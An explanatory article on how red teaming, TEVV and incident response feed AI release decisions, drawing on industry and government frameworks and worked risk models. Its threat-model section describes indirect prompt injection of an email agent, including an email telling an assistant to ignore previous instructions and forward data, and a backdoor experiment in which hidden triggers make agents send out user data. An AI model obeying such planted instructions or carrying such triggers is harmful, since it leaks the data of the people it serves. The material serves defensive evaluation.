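# Red Teaming, TEVV and Incident Response in AI Release Decisions

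## What a release decision is and what it needs to know

Red teaming, TEVV and incident response each produce evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Red teaming is a search for ways to make a model, or the product around it, fail. TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) is structured assessment against stated criteria. Incident response limits the damage after something has gone wrong and establishes the cause. AI developers, and increasingly governments, use this evidence to make release decisions, which cover whether to continue building a model, who may use it, and whether to withdraw it.

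### The choices

Developers face release decisions before launch day, and more than once. Training runs for a model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude can last for months, and the developer can pause a run at any point. Later, the developer decides who can use the model. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

| Choice | What it allows | How far the developer can undo it |
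|---|---|---|
| Continue training | The model gains further abilities | The developer can stop and return to an earlier saved copy |
| Allow staff use | Employees use the model for company work | Access is easy to end; changes the model made to code or research are harder to trace |
| Give access to selected users | Chosen testers or customers use it under agreed terms | The developer can end access but cannot recall what users learned or copied |
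| Release generally | The public uses it through an app or programming interface | The developer can close the service, at a cost to everyone who relies on it |
| Publish the weights | Anyone can run, alter and share the model | In practice, not at all |
| Restrict | Fewer people, tools or uses | The developer can lift the restriction |
| Withdraw | No further use through the developer's service | The developer can restore access |

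Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on private hardware and retrain it to drop its refusals, even if new dangers are discovered later. A model that stays on the developer's servers is easier to recall. In 2026 an export control directive from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to revoke access to Claude Mythos and Fable 5, then its most advanced models. Such an order works only while the company controls the weights, and even then it does not undo harm that people have already done with the model.

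The early choices matter more as models become able to do damage during training and testing. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the level of cybersecurity ability that OpenAI calls Critical.

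A month later, OpenAI went further and argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that matching their rigor will be hard.

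Use by a developer's own staff doesn't fit neatly under either training or launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats it as a separate stage: isolated computing environments contain the model during research, alignment tests and close monitoring begin with internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse begins with external use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which addresses the company's legal duties in California and the EU, has a risk assessment process that covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. A model available only to employees may still be writing the code for its successor, so having few users is weak evidence that the risk is low.

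### What the decision is about

Two products built on one model can carry very different risks. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, instructions, permissions, safeguards and users. A filter in the system may catch a dangerous answer that the model alone gives readily. The system can also make a mistake more harmful. A mistake that would merely annoy a reader in a chat window can delete a company's files when the model has permission to run commands. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting how models, users and their surroundings interact. This criticism applies to release decisions because developers nearly always release a system. The exception is a model with published weights, which other people build into systems that the developer never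 sees.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Likelihood depends heavily on scale, so expanding access from a few hundred testers to the general public changes the risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million. A tester who holds 1,000 conversations with it has a 99.9 percent chance of never seeing such advice, since (1 − 0.000001)^1000 ≈ 0.999. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would give such advice about 100 times a day.

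Harm can be accidental or deliberate. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa use "security" to mean resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts and "safety" to mean not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Many of the worst cases involve both, as when an attacker exploits a security flaw to cause a physical accident.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, with what access, and by which steps. One threat model might describe a person with no programming skill and an ordinary paid account who wants ransomware and asks for it in harmless-looking pieces. Another might describe a model that causes harm itself while working inside a company with passwords it does not need. A safeguard is anything that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output, limiting who gets access, or monitoring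 use. Refusals and account monitoring suit the ransomware case, but they do little about the unneeded passwords, for which the obvious safeguard is to remove the model's access to them.

The developer also needs an acceptance criterion, a condition on risk that must be met before it goes ahead. It should set this criterion in advance, because a company that has already paid for a model and announced a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever the tests show. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. With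 the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This result raised the standard Astra's safeguards had to meet before release.

"Sufficiently" leaves much to judgment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Other developers have comparable rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before protections are ready among the policies' shared features. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a chapter on safety and security by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which the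 European Commission describes as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

### The question each activity answers

Red teaming tests whether anyone can produce a given failure. A red team acts as an adversary or critic and tries to cause the failure through methods such as misleading instructions, odd combinations of tools, and long conversations that make the model less likely to keep refusing. Its main output is the finding, a record of a failure with the conditions needed to reproduce it and a severity rating. One success proves that the failure is possible, but a month without success is much weaker evidence that it is impossible, since a more skilled or patient attacker might still manage it.

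TEVV measures how well a system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Testers fix the tasks and the scoring beforehand so that other people can repeat the measurement, whereas a red team searches for any attack that works. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI safety, the UK government recommended basing decisions about training, securing and deploying models on both model evaluations and red teaming. According to the paper, evaluations such as benchmarks produce easily replicable numbers, while red teaming shows how an adversary could compromise or misuse a system. Official bodies disagree about whether red teaming is part of TEVV, but either way, measuring a system against requirements and searching for ways to attack it answer different questions.

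Incident response involves finding out what happened, stopping it and establishing why it occurred. It starts after an AI system causes or contributes to harm or breaches a safety or security limit, or after a near miss, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes one company's process. Automated monitoring, employees or users flag a problem, and a team then works out its root cause, scope and impact and takes steps to contain it. The evidence comes from real use, which laboratory tests don't fully reproduce, but someone may already have been harmed by the time it is available.

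The terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) overlap in everyday speech, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to distinguish them. The account below follows NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future international standard. Suppose a bank commissions an AI assistant to answer customers' questions.

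- Evaluation is the broadest term. It means determining, by a clear and documented method, whether or how far the assistant meets a set of criteria. The method might include interviews with customers or review by experts.
- Testing is one method of evaluation. The bank puts 5,000 fixed questions to the assistant and scores the answers by a procedure that others can repeat.
- Verification compares the assistant with its specification. If the bank asked for replies within three seconds and correct balances in 99 percent of cases, does it get them?
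- Validation asks whether the assistant suits its intended use. It could satisfy every line of the specification and still fail here, because most customers write in about lost cards and nobody put lost cards in the specification.

Validation is difficult for general-purpose models because it requires knowledge of the user and the setting. NIST points out that a developer knows its model well but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. A developer deciding on general release therefore cannot validate the model for every use. It can test a sample of likely uses and leave the rest to the companies that build on the model.

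Requirements also come in two kinds. Quality requirements concern whether a system does its job, such as whether the assistant gives the right balance every time. Risk requirements concern how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers both, describing TEVV as a source of evidence that systems can meet people's goals while minimizing negative impacts. Meeting one kind of requirement doesn't show that a system meets the other, and the same ability can affect both. Skill at finding security flaws makes a model more useful to engineers who repair software, but also to attackers.

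### Where the three activities come from

Red teaming takes its name from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colors in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had red teams probe classified computer systems as an attacker would. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, but within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues, who tell this history, think part of the original practice was lost. Military red teams also questioned plans and assumptions before anyone acted on them, whereas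 many AI companies bring in a red team once the product exists.

TEVV comes from quality management and software engineering. NIST takes its meanings of verification and validation from ISO 9000, a family of international quality standards for products of every kind. The institute's own work on what now counts as AI began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*. Spring and Bawa trace software TEVV back more than four decades and argue that AI needs no drastically different approach, since ordinary software has always had safety risks, unreliable behavior and an element of chance. NIST is more cautious. Engineers usually manage a complex program by splitting it into units and testing each one, but NIST warns that this is often difficult with AI because a model's effect on the parts around it is hard to predict. The older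 practice of setting requirements and checking them still applies, but many of its techniques need rebuilding for AI.

Incident response developed in computer security. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators had no central place to report what they saw or get a fix. The US defense research agency DARPA responded within weeks by funding the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University.

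*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) established that the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, after a safety analysis that had apparently left out the software. More testing before use might have helped but could not have been enough on its own, because some of the overdoses occurred only when an operator acted within a very short time, and the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. The manufacturer also had no procedure for following up reports of harm. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, it told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The machine went back into service on April 7 and overdosed another patient on April 11.

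## Where official definitions separate the three activities and where they overlap

Official bodies mostly separate incident response from red teaming and TEVV. They disagree about whether red teaming is part of TEVV or something wider. The disagreement matters when a law, contract or company policy requires one of the activities by name, because the definition then determines what work meets the requirement.

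### CISA's case for treating AI as software

Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, define AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation" and call it a subset of AI TEVV, which they place inside the older practice of software TEVV. On this view, an organization that already tests software has the right process for AI and mainly needs new tools and benchmarks. It can also save money by not running two separate testing programs.

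They defend this with three arguments, each denying a supposed difference between AI and ordinary software. One argument concerns safety and uses the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its fatal flaw was a race condition, an error in which a program carries out operations in the wrong order, and such errors are hard to reproduce. The example shows that dangerous software did not begin with AI.

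Another argument concerns validity and reliability, meaning whether a system does its job accurately and keeps doing so in unfamiliar conditions. Designers of automated braking software for cars already model and test for unusual inputs, such as slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, but the purpose of brakes is well understood. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit supported by AI companies, contrasts general-purpose models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray program is also AI, but its inputs and outputs are so limited that testers can write its requirements fairly easily. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. Software TEVV starts from requirements, but for these models, working out the requirements is a large part of the job.

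The remaining argument is that AI systems can answer the same request differently each time, but Spring and Bawa point out that ordinary software can be erratic too. A 2021 flaw in the popular web server NGINX, for example, could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a few bytes of input. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general procedure for deciding, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. Engineers can still sometimes prove properties of individual programs, especially small ones, and they do this for some safety-critical code. NIST notes in its 2025 outline that such formal verification is generally infeasible for large AI models, so their testers usually have to settle for an estimated failure rate.

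Even if all three arguments are correct, they support only placing AI TEVV inside software TEVV. They don't address whether red teaming belongs inside TEVV, which CISA includes in its definition without arguing for it. The term "third-party" is also a problem because it excludes developers' own red teams. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have published accounts of their approaches to red teaming, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

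### NIST's concept map and the responses to it

NIST's outline separates the goal of an assessment from its method. Verification and validation are kinds of evaluation with particular goals, and testing is one method that can serve either. The bank in the previous section might put 5,000 questions to its assistant to verify whether the assistant meets its specification. If the bank draws the questions from real customers' letters, the same test also helps validate whether the assistant suits its intended use.

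The outline doesn't settle where red teaming belongs. NIST warns that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields. At the 2023 DEF CON exercise, for example, participants mainly typed prompts to get chatbots to behave badly. CSET reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to red teaming in cybersecurity. A cybersecurity red team emulates a real attack, which against an AI company could mean stealing the model itself.

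Under NIST's definitions, red teaming can be evaluation without being testing. Testing, in its strict sense, needs a specified and repeatable procedure, and an attacker who changes plan after every reply doesn't follow one. Evaluation can be qualitative, but it still needs criteria and a documented method. A red team that records its goals, its access and what it will count as success is therefore carrying out an evaluation. A group that just probes a system until something alarming happens probably isn't, even if what it finds is useful.

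The international standards bodies ISO and IEC place red teaming under testing, whereas NIST's strict definition would exclude it. Their planned specification on red teaming, registered in April 2025, is Part 7 of a series called "Testing of AI", and they intend to align its methods with an existing software testing standard where appropriate. NIST plans to send its finished draft, through a US committee, to the ISO/IEC subcommittee responsible for that series, so the subcommittee may have to reconcile the two approaches.

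TechNet (2025), a lobbying group of US technology executives, instead asked NIST to distinguish assurance, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from adversarial discovery, which looks for unknown flaws. It also asked NIST to move adversarial evaluation out of an appendix and make it a core step for high-risk systems. For a person deciding on a release, this distinction is more useful than a hierarchy of terms because a system that meets all its requirements has passed the assessment, while a search that finds no unknown flaws may simply have been weak.

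None of this is final. At the end of July 2026, NIST had only an outline of its TEVV standard, and in August it invited comments on the definitions of all four terms as part of its separate TEVV-Athlon project.

### Wider meanings of red teaming and evaluation

Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to criticize an AI project through seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how an adversary might exploit the proposed system. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored data and to other systems that still depend on the old one. This is hard to fit inside TEVV because assessing a system against stated objectives means accepting those objectives, and this kind of red team may conclude that they were wrong.

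The same paper nevertheless accepts CISA's view that red teaming is a subset of TEVV. The two positions are compatible only if TEVV can include asking whether a project should exist. Validation is the part of TEVV closest to that question, but it still depends on somebody having chosen a use for the system.

A cleaner approach is to define each activity by what it tests, as *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) does. Penetration testing covers networks and applications, AI red teaming covers a model's behavior, governance red teaming examines whether oversight works under pressure, and strategic red teaming examines the assumptions behind a board's decision to adopt AI. Janssen presents this as a design that still needs trials in real organizations. Under it, a strategic red team can report how good the evidence for an assumption is, but can't establish that a system is safe or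 legal.

Hugging Face raised a different objection to NIST's outline, arguing that AI evaluation extends beyond TEVV. It listed other approaches, including benchmarks, studies of real-world impact, measurement of underlying abilities, and exploratory work that probes for unexpected behavior. Some of this dispute is about terminology, because NIST defines evaluation broadly enough to cover benchmarks and impact studies. Exploratory work is an exception because it looks for behavior that nobody had thought to write a criterion for.

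The EU Code of Practice uses a different term, "model evaluations", for a range of methods of assessing systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most advanced models may pose. Its examples include benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Like CISA, the Code treats red teaming as part of a broader category. It covers serious incidents in a separate commitment because the AI Act makes tracking and reporting them a separate duty from evaluating models.

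### Classification and use in a decision

Suppose the bank's assistant answers 4,990 of its 5,000 test questions correctly, and then a red teamer finds a series of messages that makes it reveal another customer's balance. Whether or not the finding counts as part of TEVV, it proves that the leak is possible, but the bank can't use it to estimate how often the leak would happen in ordinary use. The bank needs both results and can't average them, because the test score estimates accuracy on similar questions and is of very little use in predicting what a determined attacker could do.

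The same method can also inform two decisions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes TEVV during development and deployment from TEVV for conformity assessment, a check that a product meets a standard. The methods overlap, but a poor score might lead a developer to delay the release or an outside assessor to refuse a certificate.

Classification matters more when someone has to comply with a rule. CSET warns that regulators who use "red teaming" to mean AI testing in general will leave their requirements wide open to interpretation. A company could satisfy a loosely written red-teaming rule by prompting the model for an afternoon, without checking whether an intruder could steal it.

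The table compares the three activities by their use in a release decision. "TEVV" here means assessment against criteria that the assessors fixed beforehand.

| | Red teaming | TEVV | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | A threat model and access to the system | Requirements and a description of the intended use | An alert, a complaint or a report of harm |
| Question | Can someone make this failure happen? | How far does the system meet the criteria? | What happened, how can we stop it, and why did it happen? |
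| Method | Attacks that adapt to the system's responses | Documented measurement or review | Containment, then reconstruction of events |
| Output | Findings with steps to reproduce them and severity ratings | Scores, error estimates and judgments against the criteria | A timeline, a cause, the extent of the harm and corrections |
| Conclusion supported | The failure is possible under the recorded conditions | The system performs at this level on cases like those assessed | The failure occurred in use, with the cause the evidence supports |
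| Common misuse | Taking an unsuccessful search as proof of safety | Taking a pass as cover for risks outside the criteria | Taking a lack of reports as a lack of harm |

### The boundary with incident response

Monitoring after release can belong to either evaluation or incident response. NIST treats evaluation results as valid only for a limited time because a system's surroundings change, and some systems change too, so a developer may need to evaluate continuously. Samwald and colleagues also count monitoring after release as part of risk analysis, alongside model evaluations. Information from monitoring or a serious incident can lead a developer to broaden its assessment or start a full new one.

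Incident response also begins before anything goes wrong. The information that explains an incident is often scattered across a company, and staff may have lost or overwritten it by the time anyone notices the harm. The Code therefore calls for processes that keep track of relevant information before serious incidents occur. The resulting logs are also useful for evaluation.

The most workable dividing line is whether harm or a breach has occurred. One challenge at DEF CON was to make a chatbot reveal a credit card number. The organizers used a fake number, so a success was a finding but not a breach. If a red teamer extracts a real customer's number from a live service, the result is both, even though the red teamer meant no harm. The company can't wait for the red team's final report before closing the leak and checking whether anyone else has already used it.

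### Four borderline cases

When a developer freezes a set of jailbreak prompts (inputs meant to get a model past its restrictions) and scores every new model on it, the exercise is a test in NIST's sense, even though the prompts are attacks and writing them may well have been red teaming. ISO/IEC make the same distinction in a proposal for a related standard, which describes red teaming as adversarial and dynamic, whereas benchmarking compares results with a target set in advance. The score is useful for comparing two versions of a model on known attacks. It becomes misleading if the prompts have leaked into training data, because the model may then refuse those exact prompts but still comply with a reworded one.

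A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. It fits CISA's "third-party" definition better than an in-house red team does, and the participants are searching for failures, so the company can use their reports as red-team findings when deciding on a release. Hugging Face lists bounties under governance, as a way to gather feedback from the community. Both descriptions are reasonable. Unlike with a commissioned red team, the company doesn't control who takes part or how hard they try, so a lack of reports may mean that nobody looked. A report may also describe a flaw that other developers' systems share, and Majumdar and colleagues recommend coordination centers that would route such reports to everyone affected. If a report shows that someone has already exploited the flaw, incident response starts as well.

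In a practice drill, responders handle an invented incident. NVIDIA includes such tabletop exercises in its red teaming, according to CSET. TechNet recommends a more technical version called purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together and use the attackers' findings to test and improve detection in real time. A drill evaluates a safeguard, the company's ability to respond. Because it involves no actual harm, it isn't incident response, even if the same people follow the same procedures. If the company has promised to cut off a misbehaving system within 30 minutes, timing the team against that promise is verification. A fast time is a reason to trust the shutdown procedure, but it isn't evidence of how often the model will misbehave.

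A live monitor can support evaluation or incident response, depending on what people do with its output. If the share of conversations it flags rises from 0.2 percent one week to 0.6 percent the next, after an update, that measurement is a reason to re-evaluate the system. If one of those flags shows the assistant sending a customer's files to a stranger, staff have an incident to contain, whatever the weekly rate. Majumdar and colleagues warn that many organizations watch basic technical measures but miss gradual changes in behavior, and frequent false alarms can wear staff down until they overlook a real one. A week with few alerts is therefore weak evidence that the system is working properly, unless the company has checked which failures the monitor can detect and whether anyone acts on its alerts.

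## Turning a threat model into tests and alarms

Red teamers can use a detailed threat model to decide what to attempt, testers to decide what to measure, and incident responders to decide what to watch for.

### What goes into a threat model

A developer builds a threat model by working out who or what could start the harm, how capable they are, what access they have, which steps lead from that access to the harm, which safeguards stand in the way, and how bad the result would be. The source may be an attacker, an employee who makes a mistake, or a model that misreads its instructions.

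A threat model needs to be specific, because a red team cannot imitate an attacker described only as "a hacker". The glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, describes one kind of attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A red team can compare its own skill, time and budget with that description. The Code also requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the scenario could, so an afternoon of prompting is a poor test if those actors have months.

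The Code sets out the work in this order:

- **Identify the risks (Measure 2.1).** The developer lists risks that could stem from the model, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses. It considers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and its circumstances, such as its tools and number of users. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
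- **Write scenarios (Measure 2.2).** For each risk, the developer describes situations in which the harm might occur.
- **Gather information that doesn't depend on the model (Measure 3.1).** Sources include incident databases, market analyses, expert panels and interviews with the public.
- **Model the risk (Measure 3.3).** The developer uses the scenarios and the information to specify the pathways to harm. The Code calls this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

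These steps can overlap and repeat. For example, information gathered under Measure 3.1 also helps to identify risks under Measure 2.1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how severe a panel of 272 experts thought the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk might be over five years. Such a survey can help a developer decide which risks to write scenarios for, but somebody still has to work out the steps in each scenario.

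### An office agent and an outsider's message

The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, but its method also works for smaller decisions. Suppose an engineering firm is considering an AI agent that can read employees' mail and files and send messages on their behalf. One risk is that a confidential file leaves the firm.

Published research suggests one route of attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing something else. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the user's passport number to a stranger. The attack can work because language models often struggle to separate instructions from data. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's conversation with the agent. According to *A Systematic Survey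 of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place content where the agent will read it.

In the firm's scenario, a competitor with an ordinary email account sends what looks like a supplier's query. The message contains hidden instructions for the agent to find the firm's bid for a contract and send it to an outside address. An employee then asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. The competitor knows the published attack techniques but can't see the model's weights or the agent's design. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) makes the same assumptions about attackers in its threat model for an email assistant.

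The table turns each step into work for the three teams. The figures are illustrative.

| Step | Goal for red teamers | Requirement for TEVV | Signal and response | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Get hidden instructions past the mail filter | The filter stops 95% of attack messages and under 0.1% of ordinary mail | Filter alert: quarantine the message and search other mailboxes for copies | The attacker is an outsider who uses email |
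| The agent reads it | Get the agent to open the message during an unrelated task | The agent opens only relevant messages in 99% of tasks | Unusual reading pattern: save the logs and check the messages | The logs are complete |
| The agent follows the hidden instructions | Make the agent start work that the employee didn't request | The agent obeys at most 1 in 1,000 attack messages | Unrequested task: suspend the session | Future attacks resemble the test messages |
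| The agent opens the bid | Make the agent open a restricted file that the task doesn't need | No such file opened in 2,000 tasks | Restricted file opened without need: block access | Staff have labeled confidential files correctly |
| The agent sends the bid | Get any part of a decoy bid to an outside address | The system holds every message containing restricted material until an employee approves it | Held message: stop the agent from sending and alert security staff | Employees read the request before approving it |
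| The competitor uses the bid | Work out how much of the decoy an outsider could reconstruct | Staff can shut off the agent within 10 minutes and list every file it sent within an hour | Complaint or suspicious rival bid: trace the leak and warn those affected | Somebody notices the leak |

Splitting the attack into steps makes partial failures visible. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction but can't open the bid, the firm has kept its file but learned that one safeguard failed. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) argues for working with attack stages because classifying text only as malicious or harmless doesn't reflect how harm occurs in deployed email agents.

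The same paper warns about the common practice of training a detector on a random part of one collection of attacks and testing it on the rest. The result may greatly overstate how robust the detector is, because future attacks often differ from those in the collection. The firm would do better to reserve whole categories of attack for the test.

Whether limiting the agent's tools is a useful safeguard depends on the task. An agent that only summarizes mail doesn't need to send anything, so the firm can switch sending off. *AttriGuard* points out that this doesn't work when the attack uses a tool the task requires. If the employee asks the agent to answer the supplier, the agent must be able to send a message, so the firm has to control what the message contains and where it goes.

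The assumption that the attacker is an outsider should also have its own test. *ClawSafety* (2026) placed a hostile email among 14 to 20 legitimate ones. The agent always rejected requests from unknown addresses, but requests for data succeeded most often when they appeared to come from a team lead or direct manager. A competitor who took over a manager's account might therefore succeed where a stranger would fail, and the firm could miss this risk if it tests only messages from strangers.

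### From a possible harm to a likely one

A threat model is a hypothesis about how harm could happen. Even a successful demonstration of every step doesn't show that the harm is likely. In the BACK-REVEAL experiment, researchers trained three models to respond to hidden triggers in a conversation. When a trigger appeared, the agent looked up stored information about the user and sent it out inside a search request. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "strong evidence of feasibility but not of prevalence". The researchers had themselves altered the models and assumed that the agent could contact a server the attacker controlled.

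To estimate likelihood, the firm needs a probability for each step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose half of the attack messages pass the filter, the agent obeys 2 percent of those, it then finds and opens the bid half the time, and sends it in 40 percent of those cases. The chance that one message succeeds is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent. A thousand attempts a year would cause about two leaks.

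The phrase "given that the earlier steps have succeeded" matters because an attacker who can write a message that passes the filter may also be better than average at fooling the agent. If the agent obeys 10 percent of the messages that get through, the expected number of leaks rises from two to ten. The firm can measure this rate by testing the filter and agent together. Testing can't show how many competitors will try, so the figure of a thousand attempts has to come from incident data or expert judgment.

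### A published estimate for ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of calculation for nine types of cyberattack. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, led the project. In one scenario, about ten skilled criminals break into a small company through software exposed to the internet. They copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

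The model multiplies four quantities. The estimates below are for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help.

| Input | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | About 700 ransomware affiliates, narrowed by size, target and method |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
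| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each step, such as 25% to 90% for breaking in | Security reports and expert review |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | Recovery: $0.3 million to $1.5 million; ransom: $50,000 to $400,000 | Industry surveys and payment data |

The chance of success is itself a product of nine steps, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' tactics. They range from breaking in (60 percent) and running malicious code (50 percent) to encrypting the files (80 percent):

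0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Each step has at least a 50 percent chance of success, but about 94 percent of attempts fail at some step. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are weak. Criminals rarely publish their failures, so Murray and colleagues found little data on attempted attacks. They estimated the 350 attempts by dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10 percent. An error in that rate would therefore affect two of the four inputs.

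To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 security competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programs. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. In a procedure called a Delphi study, the experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and combined the simulated experts' answers by drawing 100,000 random samples from their ranges.

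With the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely loss was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million figure isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the baseline was calculated by simple multiplication. When the researchers compared averages, AI increased the expected loss in this scenario and in six of the other eight. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

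The upper end of the range is about 200 times the lower end, which is too wide to determine whether a release is acceptable, and the researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They also leave improvements in defenses out of their model and assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. They suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets past the AI's safeguards. A developer would need that probability to decide on a release, and its own red teaming and TEVV could help estimate it.

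The model's structure is currently more useful than its dollar figures. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a risk model can show where more testing would most reduce uncertainty and which bottlenecks safeguards should target. Numbers do make a forecast easier to check. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses barely change, its makers have a clear reason to review it.

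Other risks are harder to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied the same method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, but found too little evidence on biological weapons to set a numerical minimum for that threshold. A developer can still map the steps to a biological attack and test some of them, but multiplying guesses would make the result look more precise than it is.

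### Harms missing from the threat model

If red teaming, TEVV and monitoring all use one threat model, they share its gaps. When a harm is missing from the model, the red team may have no goal related to it, TEVV may have no requirement for it, and the monitoring system may have no alarm for it. All three can then find no problems because none of them checked for that harm, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. CSET describes the Code's process as one that developers repeat until the risk is acceptable across all identified risks, so a risk that nobody identified can't delay the release.

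The office agent could leak a file without any hostile message. It might attach the wrong document to a genuine reply, or show the bid to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. Its model might also contain a hidden trigger, like those in BACK-REVEAL, that sends data out in a search request. This would not set off the firm's alarms if they monitored only outgoing mail.

Methods for choosing scenarios can make such omissions more likely. Murray and colleagues favored kinds of attack that had happened before and removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateur hackers attacking critical infrastructure. This was a sensible way to keep the project manageable, but AI may change which combinations are realistic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that an attacker's skill no longer limits an attack's complexity as it traditionally did, because AI can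 supply expertise instantly. It cites criminals with no expertise in cryptography who sell ransomware. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely novel AI-enabled threats would require a different approach.

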